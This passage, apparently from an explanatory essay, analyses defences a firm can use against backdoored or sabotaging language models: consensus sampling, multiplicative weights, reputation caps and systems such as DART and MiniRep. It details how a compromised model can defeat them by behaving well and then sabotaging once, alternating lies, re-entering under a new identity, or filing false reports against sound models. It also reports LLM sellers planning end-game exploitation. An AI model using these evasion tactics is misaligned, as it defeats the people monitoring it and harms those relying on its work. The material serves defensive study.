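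Two variants in the same paper make different compromises. One flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase, which would avoid about half of the extra unsafe answers. The other is for models that don't reveal probabilities, and asks each model to score every candidate answer instead. A compromised model can give its own answer full marks and every other answer zero, because scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to match how the model actually behaves. The original guarantee therefore doesn't apply. (A further variant removes models from the draw after later evidence suggests they are unsafe.)

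### Making models overlap more

Consensus sampling can abstain less often and keep its guarantee only if the safe models overlap more. One way to increase the overlap is to train the models alike. Vyas and colleagues trained their image generators on separate data but used the same random noise for each, and the models then produced similar pictures from the same starting noise. The noise was unrelated to the training images, so sharing it could not pass a protected photo from one model to another.

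Sharing more than this can undermine the reason for having several models. Kalai and colleagues suggest giving one model several different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The versions should overlap well, but a backdoor in the model's weights could affect all of them. The firm needs models that behave alike on ordinary requests but differently when one is compromised. Training models with the same recipe on separate data comes closest to this, though an attacker who can publish 250 poisoned pages can probably publish enough to reach every part of the data.

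Kalai and colleagues also propose using a small model that is unlikely to be capable of subtle sabotage. Several large models could each write a short hint, and the small model would write the answer. The firm could apply consensus sampling by treating the small model with each hint as a separate source. Because the hints are short, these sources should overlap much more than the large models' own answers would. The firm would need probabilities only from the small model, which it could run itself, so it could use hints from the three models it rents as text-only services. The small model's ability would limit the quality of the answers, and a backdoor in it would affect every source.

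The large models could also act as gatekeepers that check whether the small model's answer is valid. Another proposal is to train capable models to write much like the small model while meeting a standard of correctness. Kalai and colleagues leave these ideas for future work.

They point to copyright research as a sign that a strict method can become more practical. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) introduced CP-Fuse, which picks each token so that the text so far remains about equally likely under two models. It reproduced substantially less memorised text than the earlier method of Vyas and colleagues. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) also includes a test with three models. However, CP-Fuse addresses memorisation, and a hostile model might exploit the balancing by giving good text a low probability,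 which could push the combined output towards the hostile model's choice of words.

The firm's simplest change is to accept a looser guarantee by multiplying every acceptance chance by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but multiplies the bound on risk by 2ᴸ and lets each answer leak about L more bits. With R = 4 and L = 20, the bound is about four million times the safe models' risk. For the 12-character password, the bound is still only about one in 10¹⁵. But each answer could now leak 22 bits, so four answers might reveal the 67-bit secret, and a single answer could reveal a six-digit code.

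## Changing how far each model is trusted as results come in

As the firm uses its models, tests fail, engineers find bugs, and occasionally someone discovers a flaw that looks deliberate. A fixed random draw ignores this evidence. The firm could instead give more work to the models with the best records, which usually improves the answers. But a compromised model can build up a good record before it does any harm.

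### Multiplicative weights

The standard method is called multiplicative weights. Every model starts with a weight of 1, and the firm picks a model for each task with probability proportional to its weight. After the task, the firm gives every model a loss between 0, for a good answer, and B, for the worst possible one. It then multiplies each model's weight by

e^(−η × loss/B),

where η sets the severity of the penalty. With ten models and η = 0.043, one maximum loss lowers a model's chance of selection from 10% to 9.6%. If the model has 50 more maximum losses than each of the others, its chance is 1.3%.

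Over T tasks with n models, the firm's expected total loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most

B·√(T ln n / 2).

For ten models and 10,000 tasks this is 107·B, or about 1% of B per task.

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at n. If losses are in units of B, a task on which the firm expects to lose ℓ multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T tasks the sum is therefore at most n·e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the firm's expected total loss. But the sum is also at least the best model's own weight, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that model's total loss. Putting the two together gives

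L − L* ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8,

and the right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln n / T), which is 0.043 here. The proof makes no assumption about why a model gives bad answers, so the guarantee holds even if some of the models are hostile.

### Missing and false results

The firm usually gives each task to only one model, so it seldom learns how the other nine would have done. This is a bandit problem. The Exp3 method divides the chosen model's loss by the probability of having picked it, and counts the other models' losses as zero. A loss of 1 counts as 10 if the model had a 10% chance of being picked. This weighting makes the estimates correct on average but much noisier, and the allowance rises to B·√(2Tn ln n), or 679·B in the same example.

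Some of the results may also be false. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) considers options whose average results stay the same except where an attacker alters them. Its algorithm runs several copies of a selection rule at different speeds. The slow copies receive only a small random share of the results, so limited tampering hardly affects them, and the faster copies stop using any option that a slow copy rejects. The extra loss is proportional to the total amount of tampering, which the algorithm doesn't need to know in advance. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) later removed a factor that made tampering more harmful when the options were nearly equal in quality. Both methods suit a firm whose customers sometimes file false complaints. They are less useful against a model that changes its own behaviour, because they assume that its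 underlying quality is stable.

### A model that waits

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that takes a weighted average of two advisers' predictions. The honest adviser is right with probability μ. The malicious one always knows the right answer and wants the system to do badly. Each time an adviser is wrong, the system multiplies that adviser's weight by a fixed number ε below 1. If the malicious adviser has to plan all its answers in advance, lying every time is close to the best it can do. Its weight then shrinks toward zero, and the system's average loss approaches 1 − μ, the honest adviser's own error rate.

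Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) showed in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* that an adviser can do more damage by reacting to events. It lies until it loses some weight, tells the truth until a mistake by the honest adviser restores that weight, and then lies again. With μ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and equal starting weights, this raises the average loss from 10% to 11.5%. No tactic can raise it above 1 − μ², or 19%. If the penalty for a mistake gradually becomes milder, the long-run average loss returns to 10% whatever the malicious adviser does.

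These results treat every task as equally important, but an attacker can save its one bad answer for the task that matters most. Suppose the firm gives all five models the same 1,000 routine tasks. The four sound models each fail 10% of them, and the compromised model fails none. With η = 0.036, the best value for five models and 10,000 tasks, the compromised model's share of the work rises from 20% to 90%. If it failed 5% of the tasks, its share would still reach 60%.

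A single act of sabotage barely changes this. If the model that reached 90% then causes ten maximum losses while the others cause none, it still gets 86% of the work. The firm should therefore remove a model at once when it has proof of sabotage, rather than treat the sabotage as an ordinary error.

The guarantee permits all this because its allowance is a multiple of the worst loss, B. If an ordinary error costs the firm $1,000 and a backdoor in the login routine costs $10 million, then B is $10 million and the allowance for ten models, 107·B, is more than $1 billion. With B that large, the method is also useless for ordinary work, because 1,000 ordinary errors would lower a model's weight by only 0.4%. If the firm sets B at $1,000 instead, the weights respond properly to ordinary errors, but the guarantee no longer covers the backdoor.

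Language models may think of such tactics by themselves. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), models acted as sellers in a simulated market that relied on reputation, and researchers probed their plans for signs of manipulation. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when its reputation would stop mattering. About 63% showed signs of planning to return under a new identity, and about 23% of exploiting differences in value between sales, which usually means earning trust on cheap sales and cheating on expensive ones. These were intentions in a game that rewarded cheating, so the rates are weak evidence about coding work.

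Multiplicative weights are vulnerable to new identities. After the 1,000 tasks above, each sound model has a weight of about 0.03, so a newcomer that started at 1 would get far more work than any of them. A provider could exploit this by renaming a model that had a bad record. The firm should give a newcomer a low weight until the model has results of its own.

### Capping the weights

The firm can limit what a good record buys. On high-stakes tasks it can set a cap, κ, on any one model's probability of selection. It cuts any larger probability to κ and shares the excess among the other models in proportion to their weights, repeating this if another model then exceeds the cap. With f compromised models, the exposure on those tasks is then

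w ≤ fκ,

however good their records are. A cap of 0.3 would reduce the patient model's share from 90% to 30%. The cap can't be lower than 1/n, which is the uniform draw.

The price is that the firm uses its best model less. Suppose the five models give acceptable answers 86%, 84%, 82%, 80% and 79% of the time. Always using the first gives 86%. Under a cap of 0.3, the best the firm can do is 83.6%, and a uniform draw gives 82.2%. At $1,000 per ordinary error, the cap costs $24 per task. It also moves 70% of the tasks away from the top model, so it pays for itself if that model's chance of causing a $10 million loss on a task exceeds the other models' chance by more than

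24 / (0.7 × 10,000,000),

or about 3.4 in a million. If the top model is no riskier than the others, the cap doesn't reduce the expected loss. An attacker has good reason to target the model that the firm uses most, however, so the top model may well be riskier.

Capping each model's chance of being drawn doesn't keep a compromised model away from high-stakes tasks for long, because the draw is still random. When one bad answer is enough to do the harm, the firm would do better to have the models vote, with each model's share of the vote capped at κ. If f models are compromised and fκ is below one half, they can't win unless a sound model mistakenly votes with them. With two compromised models, κ has to be below 0.25.

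Models that share a base model also need a cap on their combined weight, since one backdoor could control all of them. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits the combined weight of m copies of the same model to 1 + 0.15(√m − 1) times the weight of the strongest copy. Three copies with equal weights therefore count as about 1.11 models instead of three.

### Late discoveries and false accusations

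Engineers may find a planted flaw months after a model wrote it. Multiplicative weights can easily incorporate a late result because the order of the multiplications doesn't matter. Once the firm applies the penalty for the flaw, the model's weight is the same as if the firm had known about the flaw immediately.

The trouble is the work that the model did in the meantime. If it had 60% of the tasks and the flaw took 1,000 tasks to surface, the firm has about 600 tasks to recheck. The guarantee also weakens. Suppose every result arrives d tasks late. The firm could run d + 1 copies of the method in turn, so that each copy has its last result before its next task. Adding up their guarantees gives

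B·√((d + 1)T ln n / 2).

For ten models, 10,000 tasks and a delay of 1,000 tasks, this is about 3,400·B, a third of the largest possible loss. The firm can shorten the delay by having engineers closely examine a random sample of finished work. It could also wait before raising a model's share of important tasks after a run of good results.

An attacker can get the same advantage by making the sound models look bad. In the five-model example, 100 false reports of a maximum loss against each of the four sound models would give the compromised model 90% of the work, the same share as 1,000 perfect answers did. The reports could come from customers or from a compromised model that reviews the others' code. The firm should therefore count a loss against a model only when it can reproduce the failure. An attacker could also send requests on which a particular sound model really does fail. The firm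 could give the same requests to the whole pool to find out whether that model was unusually weak or the requests were unusually hard.

### After one model fails

Finding that one model is compromised is also evidence about the others. In the earlier example of shared poison, each model had a 5% chance of being compromised. If the firm finds that poison in one model, the chance for each of the other four rises to 50%, the rate at which developers' filters missed it. The chance that at least one of the four is compromised is then 94%. If the cause was instead private to one developer, such as a dishonest employee, the chance for models from other developers stays at 5%. A firm that thinks the two explanations are equally likely should estimate a 27.5% chance that each of the other models is compromised, and should stop using them for login code until it has tested the trigger on them.

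Relatedness also matters after ordinary failures. When the firm can check answers easily, it can use a cascade, trying one model at a time until an answer passes. Suppose model A fails 10% of tasks, model B fails 12% and model C fails 20%. B is closely related to A, and their failures have a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.1 for A and C. If A has failed, B succeeds about 30% of the time and C about 68%. C is therefore the better second choice, even though it fails more often overall. Trying A and then C solves 96.8% of tasks with an average of 1.1 attempts per task.

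This works only if the check can detect a failure, and ordinary tests can't detect that a login routine accepts a secret password. An attacker can also push a request on to the second model by making the first one fail.

### Tests on language models

Several recent systems keep a score for each model, but many were tested only against attackers that misbehave from the start. For *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) trained a small Qwen model to score each message in a debate. Each protected debater ignores the lowest scorers for the rest of that debate. With five honest agents and three hostile ones, the system classified 86% to 92% of agents correctly, although Feng and Pan report in the abstract that it detects close to 100% of malicious agents within two rounds. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents. At a rate of 10%, a group of five honest agents would lose at least one member 41%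 of the time if the errors are independent. Feng and Pan argue that gradual manipulation would also lead to exclusion, but all six attacks in their main experiments start immediately.

Checking models only occasionally makes it easier for a patient attacker to misbehave undetected. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* sets each agent's trust to the square of its accuracy on warm-up questions, so 80% accuracy earns a trust of 0.64. One version then freezes these values, so an attacker that behaves well during the warm-up would keep its trust when it later misbehaves. Another version updates them on a random 20% of later questions, so it would miss a single attack 80% of the time.

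The feedback version of Reliable Consensus Sampling acts after the firm discovers that an answer was unsafe. It flags the model that gave that answer the highest probability and leaves it out of the draw for similar tasks. In the simulations of *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, about 90% of the flagged models were unsafe. That is far better than chance, since fewer than half of the models in the main tests were unsafe, but it doesn't measure how many unsafe models the method missed. The method also needs to store the probabilities where no model can alter them later. It can also flag the wrong model. If sound models sometimes make the same error, a compromised model can avoid being flagged by giving the error a slightly lower probability than the most confident sound model does.

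#### Adversaries that wait

*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested patient attackers by simulating 19 honest agents and three malicious ones that behaved well until round 30. The system checked every output and permanently removed an agent if its last five tasks looked too suspicious. Once the attacks began, the agent that corrupted all its work was removed after two rounds, the one that corrupted 70% after 11, and the one that corrupted 60% after 20. An agent that corrupted only 20% would probably never have reached the threshold for removal.

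Stricter settings catch attackers sooner but remove more honest agents. With the lowest threshold that Kumal and colleagues tried, detection took 7.3 rounds on average, and the system removed 13.2% of honest agents. With thresholds high enough to avoid removing any honest agents, detection took up to 15.7 rounds. Judging agents on their last 20 tasks instead of their last three raised the detection delay from 6.1 rounds to 48.

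MiniRep was tested more realistically, on answers from real models. Ten agents answered 100 tasks, and in two of the seven attacks the three malicious agents behaved honestly for the first 30. MiniRep combines each agent's record with a check of its current answer, so a suspicious answer counts against an agent even if its record is good. A flagged agent loses almost all its weight and stays restricted for three tasks, and its recent score falls faster after bad work than it recovers after good work. On programming tasks with patient attackers, MiniRep beat the best of seven rival methods in five of eight settings, tied in two and lost in one. The gains were only one to three tasks in 100, and Zhang and colleagues had trained MiniRep's detectors on the same kinds of patient attack.

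Keeping any record of the models' past results mattered more than the choice of reputation system. Across all seven attacks, a plain majority vote solved 52% of the programming tasks, while MiniRep and the best conventional reputation system both solved about 78%. But these figures are averages over the whole period of attack, and a firm that fears a backdoor cares most about the first malicious act. *DynaTrust* (2026) has a similar limit, because it lets trust rise slowly and collapse only after a confirmed malicious act. This stops an exposed agent from quickly regaining influence but can't undo that act.

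Revoking permissions can at least limit what an agent does next. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) simulates an agent whose factual reliability falls from about 0.9 to 0.3 at step 80 while its agreeableness stays the same. The system tracks both qualities separately and withdraws the agent's high-risk permissions when its combined trust falls below 0.55. A system that tracked only agreeableness would never have withdrawn them. However, the drop in reliability was large and lasting, and a model that planted one flaw and then went back to good work would be much harder to notice.
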